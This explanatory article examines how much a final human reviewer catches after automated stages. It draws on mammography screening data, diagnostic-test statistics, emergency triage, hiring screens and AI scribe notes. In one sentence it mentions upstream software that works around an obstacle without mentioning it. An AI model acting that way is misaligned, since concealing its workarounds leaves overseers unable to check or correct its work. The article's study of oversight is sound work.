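# Does a human check at the end of an automated pipeline catch errors made upstream?

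## What does a reviewer at the end of an automated pipeline see?

Human review is one of the most common safeguards for AI systems. Software sorts, scores, corrects or drafts something, and a person checks the result before anyone acts on it. The final reviewer, the person whose check comes last, seldom starts from the raw material. An upstream stage, meaning any automated step that acts on cases before a person sees them, has already cut the material down or changed it. The number of errors the reviewer can catch therefore depends partly on skill and partly on what the upstream stages pass on.

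BreastScreen Norway, the national breast cancer screening programme, offers women aged 50 to 69 a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) every two years, and two radiologists read each one. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran commercial software over about a million examinations from 2004 to 2021. They worked out what would have happened if the software had cleared the 70% with the lowest scores and radiologists had read only the rest. About 712,000 mammograms would have gone unread, including 732 of the 7,789 with a recorded cancer. Radiologists had found 107 of those 732 cancers at the time, including 12 that both readers had independently rated as suspicious. The other 625 were found later, within two years of the screen.

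However good the radiologists were, they could not have found any of the 732 by reading the remaining 30%. But this was a calculation on past records, and no mammogram actually went unread. In Norway's live trial, one radiologist still reads the mammograms that the software rates as low risk, and the software's rating determines only whether a second radiologist reads them too (Norwegian Institute of Public Health, *AIMS Norway*). Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*) interpret the EU's AI Act as requiring human oversight of AI decisions in health care. They add that nobody has yet defined what oversight involves, and that the definition might one day allow software to read low-risk mammograms alone.

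### Filter, residual and drafting arrangements

Letting software clear most mammograms is a filter arrangement, in which a person sees only the cases the software doesn't clear. Many firms handle expense claims the same way. Software approves the claims that look routine and sends the unusual ones to a clerk, who sees them in full, including receipts. The clerk never sees the approved claims, so even a very careful clerk can't catch a padded taxi fare that looked routine. The firm's human check can therefore catch errors only in the claims the software refers.

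The number of cases referred to a reviewer can depend on technical choices the reviewer knows nothing about. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in such things as whether the model saw worked examples or reasoned before answering. Their accuracy was similar, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that referred any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have referred 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. This was partly because the score came from a single point in the model's output, which could fall before the final answer when the model reasoned first. The experiment included no human reviewers, so it does not show how they would have judged the referred answers.

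In a residual arrangement, the machine removes the errors it detects and a person checks what remains, as when a proofreader reads text that has been through autocorrect. Every remaining mistake is on the page, so the proofreader has a chance to catch it. But the mistakes autocorrect leaves are the ones it could not tell from correct text, such as "form" for "from", and a tired proofreader may miss them too. Autocorrect also adds mistakes, for example by changing an unusual surname into a common word. The proofreader normally sees only the corrected text, with no record of the changes, so the wrong name looks like something the writer typed. A good proofreader might catch nearly all of these mistakes or hardly any, depending on how much human blind spots overlap with the software's.

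Meeting minutes are a familiar case of the drafting arrangement, in which the machine writes a summary or product and a person approves it without going through all the source material. Software turns the recording of a meeting into a page of text, and the chair signs it off. The recording still exists, but the software is meant to save people from listening to it again. The chair can see a wrong deadline in the minutes and question it, but if the minutes leave out somebody's objection, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. A chair who attended the meeting may remember the objection, but one who was absent can't tell from the minutes that it was left out.

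Public bodies are starting to use drafting on a larger scale. Yorke points to Consult, a tool that the UK government is developing to extract themes from responses to public consultations and display them to policymakers on dashboards. A policymaker can judge whether a theme on the dashboard makes sense, but somebody has to go back to the responses to find out whether a theme is missing or whether two different complaints were grouped under one heading.

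Real pipelines often combine these arrangements. An insurer's software might settle half the claims itself and refer the rest to a claims handler with a summary of each. The handler then cannot see the settled claims and sees the others only through the software's summaries.

### How mammography screening works

Screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms, so nearly everyone who attends is healthy. In the usual European procedure, called double reading, each woman has four images taken, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them. In Norway neither radiologist knows what the other has concluded. Each scores every breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the case to a consensus meeting to decide whether to call the woman back. Britain has a similar human review called arbitration, which Public Health England's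 *Arbitration guidance* describes as the process for cases in which the readers cannot agree on what should happen next.

Women who are recalled after screening are called back for more tests before any diagnosis. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, lists ultrasound, magnified X-ray views and magnetic resonance imaging among these tests. In Norway in 2024, according to Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 7.2% of examinations went to a consensus meeting, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis, so roughly one recalled woman in five had cancer. Each radiologist's reading took a median of 25 seconds. Programmes understandably want software to take over some of the reading, since two specialists look at every examination and more than 99 in 100 examinations turn up no cancer.

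An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. According to the NHS's *Interval cancers explained infographic*, of every 1,000 women screened in Britain, 8 receive a cancer diagnosis from the screen and 3 of the others develop an interval cancer. Public Health England's *New duty of candour toolkit published to support breast services* (2017) sorts interval cancers into three groups, and the infographic gives the size of each. Of every 100 interval cancers reviewed, 80 were not visible at the last screen and have grown since, 13 had left very subtle signs that the readers took for normal tissue, and the readers simply missed 7.

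The proportion varies between reviews. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%), compared with the British 20%. A radiologist who knows that a cancer later appeared will tend to find more on the old image than one who doesn't, and there is no obvious threshold for what counts as a sign of cancer.

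### Measuring what a check catches

Describing how well a check works requires a few standard terms, all of which can be illustrated with numbers from the Norwegian case. The target is whatever the check should catch, such as a cancer on a mammogram, a false match in face recognition or a mistake in a draft. The table treats the software's 70% cut as a check in its own right. The cancer counts come from Hovda and colleagues, and the rounded figures follow from the size of the cut.

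| | Cancer | No cancer on record | All examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software passes it to the radiologists | 7,057 | about 298,100 | about 305,200 |
| Software clears it | 732 | about 711,300 | about 712,000 |
| Total | 7,789 | 1,009,419 | 1,017,208 |

Sensitivity is the share of targets that a check catches. The software passed 7,057 of 7,789 cancers to the radiologists, a sensitivity of 90.6%. Specificity is the share of non-targets that a check correctly leaves alone. The software cleared about 711,300 of 1,009,419 mammograms without cancer, a specificity of 70.5%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are targets. It was 0.77% in the whole set, and the split would have raised it to 2.3% in the radiologists' pile and lowered it to 0.1% in the cleared pile. The cleared pile held 9.4% of all the cancers, even though only about one in 970 of its mammograms belonged to a woman with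 cancer.

System sensitivity is the share of all targets that the whole pipeline catches, including those caught by its human reviewers. Double reading without software had caught 5,977 of the 7,789 cancers, or 76.7%. Hovda and colleagues estimate that this would have fallen to a little over 75% if the software had cleared 70% of examinations. The drop is much smaller than 9.4 points because two radiologists had already missed 625 of the 732 cancers in the cleared pile. A filter lowers system sensitivity only by removing targets that the reviewers would have caught. The estimate assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining 30% just as they did when those images were mixed in with the others, which cannot be tested with old records.

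All of these percentages depend on a reference standard, the best available way to establish the truth about a case. For a suspicious lump, that is a biopsy, a laboratory examination of a tissue sample. Taking a biopsy from every woman screened is impractical, so screening studies wait to see who receives a diagnosis. The percentages can change greatly depending on how long the studies wait and which diagnoses they count. If Hovda and colleagues had counted only the cancers found at screening, the software would have cleared 1.8% of cancers instead of 9.4%, and double reading would have scored 100%, because the count would have included only cancers it had found. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* compares six studies of AI errors, of which two counted only screen-detected cancers and four also counted interval cancers from 12 or 24 months of follow-up.

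Longer follow-up lowers measured sensitivity because it brings more cancers into the count. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed up 115,973 NHS mammograms for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen, and found that the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. This is not directly comparable with the Norwegian figure, which is for two readers.

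The 77% figure could also be adjusted upward, because Hovda and colleagues treated every interval cancer as a miss. The NHS guidance *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* puts the share that screening had failed to pick up at about 20%. If the same share held in Norway, which is only a guess, double reading would have caught about 94% of the cancers that a reader could have seen. Both figures are defensible, but the 77% is a share of all the cancers that women turned out to have.

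### What carries over from medicine, and what doesn't

Medicine used sequential checks long before radiologists worked with software. One strategy for finding latent tuberculosis is to give everyone a skin test and then give a blood test only to those whose skin test is positive, so the skin test acts as a filter. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 22 diagnostic pathways that formal health technology assessments examined between 2009 and 2015, of which 16 contained more than one test. The basic weakness of such sequences, according to the review, is that a patient whom the first test wrongly clears never gets the second, however sensitive the second is. Statisticians have methods for combining the accuracy of successive tests, estimating whether two tests tend to miss the same patients, and handling a reference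 standard that is faulty or covers only some of the patients. The same questions come up whenever a person checks a machine's output.

The better reason for relying on evidence from breast screening is that many of its misses are discovered later. A tumour that two radiologists overlooked usually keeps growing, and the woman eventually sees a doctor. In the NHS, screening units then review the old mammogram and classify what went wrong, if anything. According to *Breast screening reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, readers who study these images have become better at detecting small cancers. When most readers would have caught the cancer, the case counts as a safety incident and the woman is due a formal apology. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* mentions a national survey which found that units classify interval cancers in different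 ways. Still, few other fields where people check the output of earlier stages have a comparable record of the errors that every check missed.

Most AI pipelines have no comparable way to reveal missed errors. Once the software has approved the padded taxi fare and the firm has paid it, no later event is likely to bring it up, and the objection missing from the minutes may never come up again either. If an organisation in that position finds no missed errors in its records, it has learned very little. The screening figures can show what kinds of loss to expect in such a pipeline, but not how large the loss will be.

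The target may also be vague. A woman either has breast cancer or doesn't, even if it takes years to find out, but in Yorke's experiment the only available truth for each parliamentary question was the topic that human coders had assigned. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a topic and disagreed with the coders. Some of those are surely the model's mistakes. Others may be questions about, say, hospital funding in Scotland, which could reasonably go under health or government, and no independent test can settle which is right. Summaries are even harder to score. One summary can contain several errors or none, people will differ over whether an omission counts as an error, and nobody can list everything the summary rightly left out, so specificity has no clear denominator.

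## How much can the final reviewer add to the stages before it?

The reviewer in a filter arrangement can only try not to lose the targets that are left. In a residual arrangement, the machine's corrections are already in place, so anything more the reviewer catches is a gain. The same reviewer can therefore add a great deal in one pipeline and hardly anything in another, depending on the arrangement and on how often the reviewer and the machine miss the same targets.

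### Two rules for combining a machine and a person

Suppose that 10,000 cases contain 200 targets. A filter passes 600 cases to the reviewer, including 150 of the targets, and the reviewer catches 135 of those. The reviewer has caught 90% of the targets that reached the review stage, but the whole pipeline has caught 67.5% of the original 200.

The 90% is a conditional sensitivity, meaning a check's sensitivity among only those targets that got a given result at the earlier stage. Here the earlier result is that the filter passed them. The filter's own sensitivity is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and the two figures multiply:

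System sensitivity (filter) = filter's sensitivity × reviewer's conditional sensitivity on the passed targets

This gives 75% × 90% = 67.5%. Since the reviewer's share can't exceed 100%, the system can't catch a larger share of targets than the filter does. A perfect reviewer would catch all 150 targets that reach it and bring the system to 75%. Fanshawe and colleagues call this way of combining checks the AND rule, because a case counts as positive only if both checks mark it positive. It is also called "believe the negative".

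The ceiling affects which stage is worth improving. Raising the reviewer from 90% to 100% would add 15 targets. Adjusting the filter to pass 170 targets instead of 150 would add 18 with the reviewer still at 90%, though it would also give the reviewer more to check, which might lower that rate. The pass rates of successive filters also multiply, so if three upstream stages each pass 95% of the targets that reach them, fewer than 86% of the targets reach a person.

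People still install filters because they save work and prevent false alarms. In the example, the filter removes 9,350 of the 9,800 non-targets before anyone can raise a false alarm about them. Researchers often estimate a filter's effect by combining the software's results with radiologists' earlier readings. In such a simulation, as *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) points out, sensitivity can only stay the same or fall, and specificity can only stay the same or rise. Real radiologists might read differently once the software had removed some of their cases, so a live system could in principle have higher sensitivity than the radiologists had before, though not higher than the filter's.

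The residual arrangement has a different rule. Say a long document contains 200 mistakes, software corrects 150 of them, and a proofreader finds 25 of the 50 that survive. A mistake now gets through only if both the machine and the person miss it:

System sensitivity (residual) = 1 − (machine's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on the survivors)

This gives 1 − (25% × 50%) = 87.5%. The combined sensitivity now can't fall below the machine's. A proofreader who found nothing would leave it at 75%, and a perfect one would bring it to 100%. Fanshawe and colleagues call this the OR rule, or "believe the positive". Its drawback is more false alarms, since either check can raise one, and the combined specificity is never higher than that of the worse check. The calculation also counts only the mistakes that were in the document at the start. If the software adds 10 new ones, the proofreader faces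 60 mistakes, 10 of which the 87.5% leaves out.

### Conditional dependence

Both rules require the reviewer's performance on either the targets the machine passed or the ones it missed, and people seldom have that number. A vendor may publish the software's sensitivity and a hospital may know its radiologists' sensitivity, but neither figure gives the radiologists' sensitivity on the software's misses. People usually assume that the two checks are independent, so that the reviewer does equally well on both groups. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, this assumption is common because it keeps the mathematics simple and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on others.

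Conditional dependence is the tendency of two checks to agree more often, or less often, than chance would give within one group, either the targets or the non-targets. The comparison stays within one group because any two useful checks will agree fairly often overall, simply because both respond to the truth. Here it matters whether they also tend to miss the same targets. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if the dependence is positive, the second test is more sensitive among cases the first called positive and less sensitive among cases it called negative.

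A single number can capture this. Let M be the machine's sensitivity, and let R be the sensitivity the reviewer would have on all the targets. Under independence, both checks would catch a share M × R of the targets. The covariance, c, is the difference between the share they both actually catch and that prediction. The formulas below follow *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which applied them to tests for a gut disease in French sheep:

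Filter: M × R + c

Residual: 1 − [(1 − M) × (1 − R) + c]

The same c appears in both arrangements, with opposite effects. Suppose the reviewer catches one more target that the machine found and one fewer that it missed, so the reviewer's total stays the same. The machine and the reviewer now have one more target that both catch and one more that both miss. As a result, the filter catches one more target and the residual arrangement catches one fewer.

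The share of errors caught by both checks can't exceed the share caught by the weaker one, so the covariance c can be at most the smaller of M and R, minus M × R. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses this upper bound. The share caught by both and the share missed by both can't be negative, so c can't go below minus the smaller of M × R and (1 − M) × (1 − R).

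Suppose the reviewer in the running example would catch 160 of the 200 targets if given all 10,000 cases. Then M is 75%, R is 80%, and c can be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15.

| Overlap between machine and reviewer | Reviewer catches, of the 150 the machine found | Reviewer catches, of the 50 the machine missed | c | Filter | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 110 | 50 | −0.05 | 55% | 100% |
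| What chance would give | 120 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 95% |
| Running example | 135 | 25 | 0.075 | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| As large as possible | 150 | 10 | 0.15 | 75% | 80% |

In every row the two system sensitivities add up to 155%, which is M plus R, so an overlap that raises a filter's sensitivity lowers a residual check's by the same amount. The individual accuracies are the same in every row, so nobody could tell from them whether a filter would catch 55% of the targets or 75%.

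Negative dependence does occur. *Aggregating multiple test results* gives the example of two tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. A PCR test detects the virus itself, and an antibody test detects the body's response, which can take weeks to develop. By then the virus may have gone, and the PCR test is likely to be negative. Requiring both tests to be positive would miss many infected people, while accepting a positive result on either test would catch people at both stages.

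More often, two checks miss the same cases. Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate this with a stool test for bowel cancer, which looks for traces of blood. They used records from Oxford of 1,309 patients with symptoms who had taken the test twice, 10 of whom had cancer. The first test was positive for 9 of the 10, and the second was also negative for the one cancer the first had missed, so the pair caught no more than the first test alone. If the second test had been equally sensitive and independent, the pair should have caught 1 − (10% × 10%) = 99% of cancers. Presumably the test misses a tumour that doesn't bleed, however often the patient takes it. The second test also raised false alarms for another 48 of the 1,299 patients without cancer.

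Ten cancers are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the 95% confidence interval for the pair's combined sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%. The second test caught 8 cancers, all of which the first had also caught. Yet the correlation between the two tests among the cancer patients was only 0.67, the highest possible for tests with sensitivities of 90% and 80%. A second check can therefore add nothing even when its correlation with the first looks moderate.

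When nobody has measured the overlap, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. For the stool test, assuming correlations of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 lowers the predicted sensitivity from 99% to 97%, 94.5% and 92%, respectively. That range is modest for a pair of tests that each catch 90%, but it is much wider when the individual checks are weaker, as the table above shows.

Engineers learned about shared failures from software. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recall a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. We should expect this when some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

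Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often their doctors and a language model err on the same cases before adopting the model. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. That is roughly double the 7 or so shared errors expected if their errors were independent. But the doctor is still right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, which would make the doctor quite a good safeguard. Twice the chance level of shared errors can be tolerable when the person rarely errs, but it is much more serious when the person already misses a lot.

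A person may also make a better second check than another model would. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues of physicians and language models on the same 2,133 written cases, in which the physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. Written cases are less messy than real patients, so a hospital would still need to test for shared errors on its own cases, and it would need many of them. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the chance level. At the error rates in their example, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000.

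### Software and radiologists in Norway

The Norwegian screening records are large enough to measure the overlap well. The radiologists had read the mammograms without this software, so neither could have influenced the other. The counts below come from Hovda and colleagues, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

If the software had cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, it would have cleared 732 cancers and flagged the other 7,057. The radiologists had found 5,870 (83.2%) of the flagged cancers but only 107 (14.6%) of the cleared ones, for an overall sensitivity of 76.7%. If their misses had been independent of the software's, both would have missed the same cancer in about 170 cases, but the actual number was 625.

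The same pattern holds at the other cut-offs that Hovda and colleagues tried.

| Examinations cleared | Cancers cleared | Of these, found by radiologists | System sensitivity | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 363 | 21 (5.8%) | 76.5% | 84 | 342 |
| 70% | 732 | 107 (14.6%) | 75.4% | 170 | 625 |
| 80% | 1,038 | 200 (19.3%) | 74.2% | 241 | 838 |
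| 90% | 1,539 | 423 (27.5%) | 71.3% | 358 | 1,116 |

This overlap keeps the loss from a filter small. Under independence, the radiologists would have found 562 of the 732 cancers cleared at the 70% cut-off, and losing those would have lowered system sensitivity to 69.5% instead of just over 75%. The loss grows quickly at higher cut-offs, though. Raising the cut-off from 70% to 80% spares the radiologists about 102,000 more examinations and loses 93 cancers that they had found. Raising it from 80% to 90% spares them the same number again and loses another 223.

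The same figures give little reason to expect radiologists to find most of the cancers the software misses. Two radiologists and a consensus meeting had found about one in seven of the cancers that the software would clear at the 70% cut-off. That was 107 cancers in about 712,000 mammograms, or one for every 6,650. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds a reading, the two radiologists would together spend over 90 hours reading for each cancer found. A programme might still decide that finding those 107 cancers is worth the reading time.

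A 70% cut-off is a very generous definition of what the software "catches", because it counts every cancer among the about 305,000 examinations the software passes on. No programme could recall all those women. Hovda and colleagues also looked at the 3% of examinations with the highest scores on a second scale, which is meant to pick out likely cancers. If those count as the software's alarms, its sensitivity is 67.0%. The radiologists had found 93% of the cancers it flagged this way and 43% of those it didn't. In a residual arrangement, where a cancer counts as caught if either the software or the radiologists flag it, their combined sensitivity would be 81.2%, compared with 92.3% if their errors were independent. The radiologists therefore add 14 percentage points, which is a lot of cancers (1,106) but not much more than half the gain expected under independence.

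Even the 81.2% is optimistic, because it assumes that further tests would have confirmed every cancer the software flagged. The 1% of examinations with the highest scores included 147 that preceded an interval cancer. In 51 of those, at least one radiologist had already been suspicious enough to send the case to a consensus meeting, and in 21 the programme had recalled the woman and found no cancer. An extra alarm from the software might have made no difference to some of those women. Hovda and colleagues also had no record of whether the software was reacting to the right spot, or even the right breast.

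The radiologists did not always see much in the 107 cancers that the software rated low. In 40 of them, one reader had given the lowest score and the other had given a 2, which means "probably benign". The tumours also differed in appearance. Among the invasive tumours with a recorded appearance, the most common feature in the software's top 3% was a mass with spikes radiating from it, a classic sign of cancer, while the most common features in those it would have cleared were asymmetries and ordinary masses, which are often harmless. Hovda and colleagues note that radiologists rely on a woman's earlier mammograms in reading such cases, whereas the software scored the four images from each examination. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a reviewer is most likely to catch a machine's misses when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks.

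Norway isn't unusual. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines software that either clears mammograms before a radiologist sees them or recalls women without waiting for a radiologist. It proves, for several common models of two correlated scores, that a stronger correlation between the software's and the radiologist's scores on the cancers helps the clearing arrangement and hurts the recalling one. On healthy women, the effects are reversed. Software that clears mammograms removes many of the radiologist's false alarms if it raises its own about different women, but few if both are suspicious of the same women.

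They then measured the correlations in three sets of mammograms, from Atlanta, Stockholm and the Netherlands. The correlations were 0.40, 0.67 and 0.45 among the cancers, and 0.09, 0.07 and 0.29 among the healthy women. A filter needs this combination of higher correlation among cancers and lower correlation among healthy women. In the Atlanta images, radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3% and the software, at its strictest setting, 72.3%. If the two were independent, the filter arrangement would have a sensitivity of about 55%, but it actually had 62.2%. Specificity rose from 76.8% to 93.4%. In the Stockholm data, the software could clear half of the healthy women with hardly any loss of sensitivity. When Mastrianni and colleagues split the women into four groups by breast density, sensitivity fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any group.

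In all three sets, models that included the measured correlation matched the data better than models that assumed independence. These calculations, like the Norwegian ones, used existing readings. Mastrianni and colleagues think radiologists would be unlikely to keep the same threshold for suspicion if software had already removed the low-risk cases.

### Cancers that nobody could have seen

The 625 cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed are all interval cancers, and many of them, as in the British reviews, were probably not visible at the last screen. The calculation would count a cancer that wasn't visible as evidence of dependence, but missing it doesn't show that the software and the radiologists share a weakness, because there was nothing on the image to find.

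*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) collects reviews that estimate how common such cancers are. In a review of 692 Welsh cases, 57.8% were true interval cancers, with nothing visible at the time of screening, 17.7% were misses, and 10.0% were occult, meaning mammography doesn't show them. In an Italian review of 130 cases, 55% were true interval cancers, 22% were misses, and 24% had shown minimal signs.

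The estimated share of interval cancers due to reader error depends heavily on how the old images are reviewed. The Italian reviewers saw them mixed in with normal ones. In Switzerland, Subelack and colleagues also added 90 normal mammograms so that their three radiologists wouldn't expect to find a cancer every time. In other studies, the reviewers know where the tumour appeared. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* that a systematic review of screening programmes put the share between 4% and 40%.

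A visible cancer can go undiagnosed even when the readers notice it. Of the 37 Swiss cancers that the reviewers thought were potentially missed, doctors had investigated 15 further at the time, sometimes with a biopsy, and concluded that there was no cancer. The error in those cases came after the reading stage.

Software also finds less in mammograms where people can see nothing. In the Swiss cases, it gave the potentially missed cancers an average score of 54 out of 100 and the others 23. The study by Moshina and colleagues is more directly relevant because they sorted cancers by both visibility and software score. Three experienced radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers from Bergen in Norway, where women had been screened with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that takes images in thin layers. The radiologists had the later diagnostic images and the location of each tumour, but not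 the software's results. They judged that 19 of the cancers (41%) hadn't been visible at screening and that 8 (17%) had been obvious. The rest had left signs that were subtle or not specific to cancer.

The software gave 19 of the 46 cancers a low score, between 1 and 7 out of 10, so both it and the readers missed them. Most of these, 12 of the 19, had not been visible. Three had subtle signs of some significance, three had non-specific signs, and one was obvious. Of the 17 cancers with the top score of 10, 7 were obvious and 4 were invisible. In this small sample, then, the software gave high scores to most of the obvious cancers that the readers had missed.

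These proportions allow a rough correction of the Norwegian figures, but an uncertain one, because they come from 46 cancers, a different product and a different type of image. If 1 in 19 of the 625 shared misses was obvious, the software and the radiologists both missed 33 visible cancers. The radiologists would then have found 107 of the 140 visible cancers that the software would clear, or 76%. If the significant but subtle cases also count as visible, the figure is 45%. For the visible cancers that the software would pass on to them, the same method gives 95% and 91%. On either count, the radiologists are still worse at finding the cancers the software would clear than those it would pass on, but they are a far better safeguard than the raw 14.6% suggests.

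The harm from the filter doesn't depend on how a target is defined. Radiologists had found the 107 cancers, so those were certainly visible, and clearing them would have been a loss. The definition only makes a large difference to how weak the reviewer appears on the software's misses. In a field without such reviews of old cases, a large number of shared misses could mean either that the reviewer should have done better or that no reviewer could have.

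The choice of cases also helps to explain why studies disagree about whether software can catch what radiologists miss. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, started with 729 cancers found at screening in Australia, in women whose previous mammogram two radiologists had reported as normal. Experts judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible on that earlier mammogram and should have led to action. Two AI models caught 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that counted as properly detected. This suggests mild positive dependence between the models' errors and the radiologists'. Both models also did worse on tumours whose position the experts couldn't agree on.

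*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports much worse results. Its patients had previously had breast surgery or had a biopsy marker in the breast, and 18 of them developed cancer after a negative screen. The software marked the right place in 3 cases. In the other 15, it gave a low score or marked a different part of the breast. Magnetic resonance imaging, which can reveal tumours that a mammogram doesn't, detected half of the 18 cancers. Jiang and colleagues' missed group included only cancers that an expert could see on the earlier mammogram, whereas this study included every cancer that followed a negative screen.

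## Which upstream errors never reach the reviewer?

Upstream software can keep an error from the reviewer in several ways. It can clear a mammogram that shows a cancer, place an urgent case too far down a queue, leave a fact out of a draft, work around an obstacle without mentioning it, or run with settings that are wrong for every case. In each situation, the reviewer may do everything the job asks and still approve something wrong. The evidence that would have revealed the error differs between these situations, and so does the remedy.

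### Cases wrongly cleared or rejected

A recruiter who sees only the forty applications that a screening program let through will probably spot a weak applicant within minutes, but will never know if the program rejected a strong one. The recruiter can therefore complain only about the weak applicants. If they keep coming, the recruiter will ask for a stricter screen, and the firm will see the shorter, better shortlist as an improvement even if the stricter screen also rejects more good people.

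The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought a case like this against iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the commission, the company had set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants for this reason. One of them reapplied with a more recent birth date and otherwise the same details, and got an interview offer. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

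Anyone reading the applications that got through would have found nothing wrong with them. To catch the error in a single case, that person needed the rejected application and the reason for the rejection. A weaker clue was that none of the applications that got through came from a woman over 54, which someone who knew roughly who applies for tutoring work might have noticed. But a screen leaves that kind of gap only if it removes a whole recognisable group, not if it rejects good applicants more or less at random. The error was also easier to expose because the software followed a plain age rule, so two applications were enough to reveal it. A statistical model that gives a little weight to each of a hundred details would be much harder to catch by changing one birth date.

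### Cases ranked too low

Many pipelines rank cases without removing any, and a person works down the list. Every case stays available, but the reviewer runs out of time, so a low-ranked case can go unseen just as if it had been filtered out. If a security team receives 300 alerts a day and gets through 100, nobody reviews an alert that the software ranks 250th. Even when the reviewer does reach the bottom of the list, some cases there will have needed attention sooner.

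Emergency departments have faced this problem for decades, mostly without any AI. A nurse assesses each patient on arrival and assigns a priority, and doctors see the most urgent patients first. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, to 5. In a 2023 paper in JAMA Network Open, Sax and colleagues evaluated the index using 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. They compared each patient's priority with the care the patient turned out to need, and concluded that the priority was wrong in 32.2% of visits, too high in 28.9% (over-triage) and too low in 3.3% (under-triage).

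The 3.3% is low because it is a share of all visits, and most people who come to an emergency department are not in immediate danger. Among patients who went on to need treatment to keep them alive, nurses had put 65.9% in the top two levels, so about a third had started further down the queue.

Overall accuracy hides this almost completely. At the rates Sax and colleagues found, the priority was right in 67.8% of visits. A new system that halved over-triage but doubled under-triage would be right in about 79%, which would look like a clear improvement to anyone who saw only that number.

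Ramaswamy and colleagues reported under-triage separately in a 2026 Nature Medicine study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public. They gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared its advice on how soon to seek care with the clinicians' own. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some people with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two. The rate may differ for real patients, and it may be out of date because OpenAI has since released new models. The pattern would be worrying even at a lower rate, because the emergencies the assistant under-triaged were those that weren't obvious yet.

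The doctor who sees an under-triaged patient examines the patient directly rather than relying on a summary. A more careful examination may well find the illness, but it can't undo the hours of delay. Somebody needed to reassess the patient, or check a new set of vital signs, while the patient was still waiting.

### Facts left out of a draft

AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, and the doctor's signature is supposed to be the safeguard against errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. Of the consultations, 57 were British primary-care recordings with real clinicians and actors as patients, and 45 came from a collection of American outpatient encounters. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

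Language models did nearly all the checking. One model went through every note twelve times, looking for a particular type of failure on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of those against the full transcript, and a third model settled disagreements. 618 findings survived, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Separate passes often found the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

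The findings included 207 cases of wrong output, 181 additions, 143 omissions, 46 pieces of irrelevant or misplaced text, and 41 that didn't fit the classification scheme. The difference between additions and omissions matters most to a reviewer, because an addition at least appears on the page. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe named the patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. A doctor who reads such a note before signing it has a fair chance of noticing the error, because the doctor knows who the patient was and that a physical examination can't be done by telephone.

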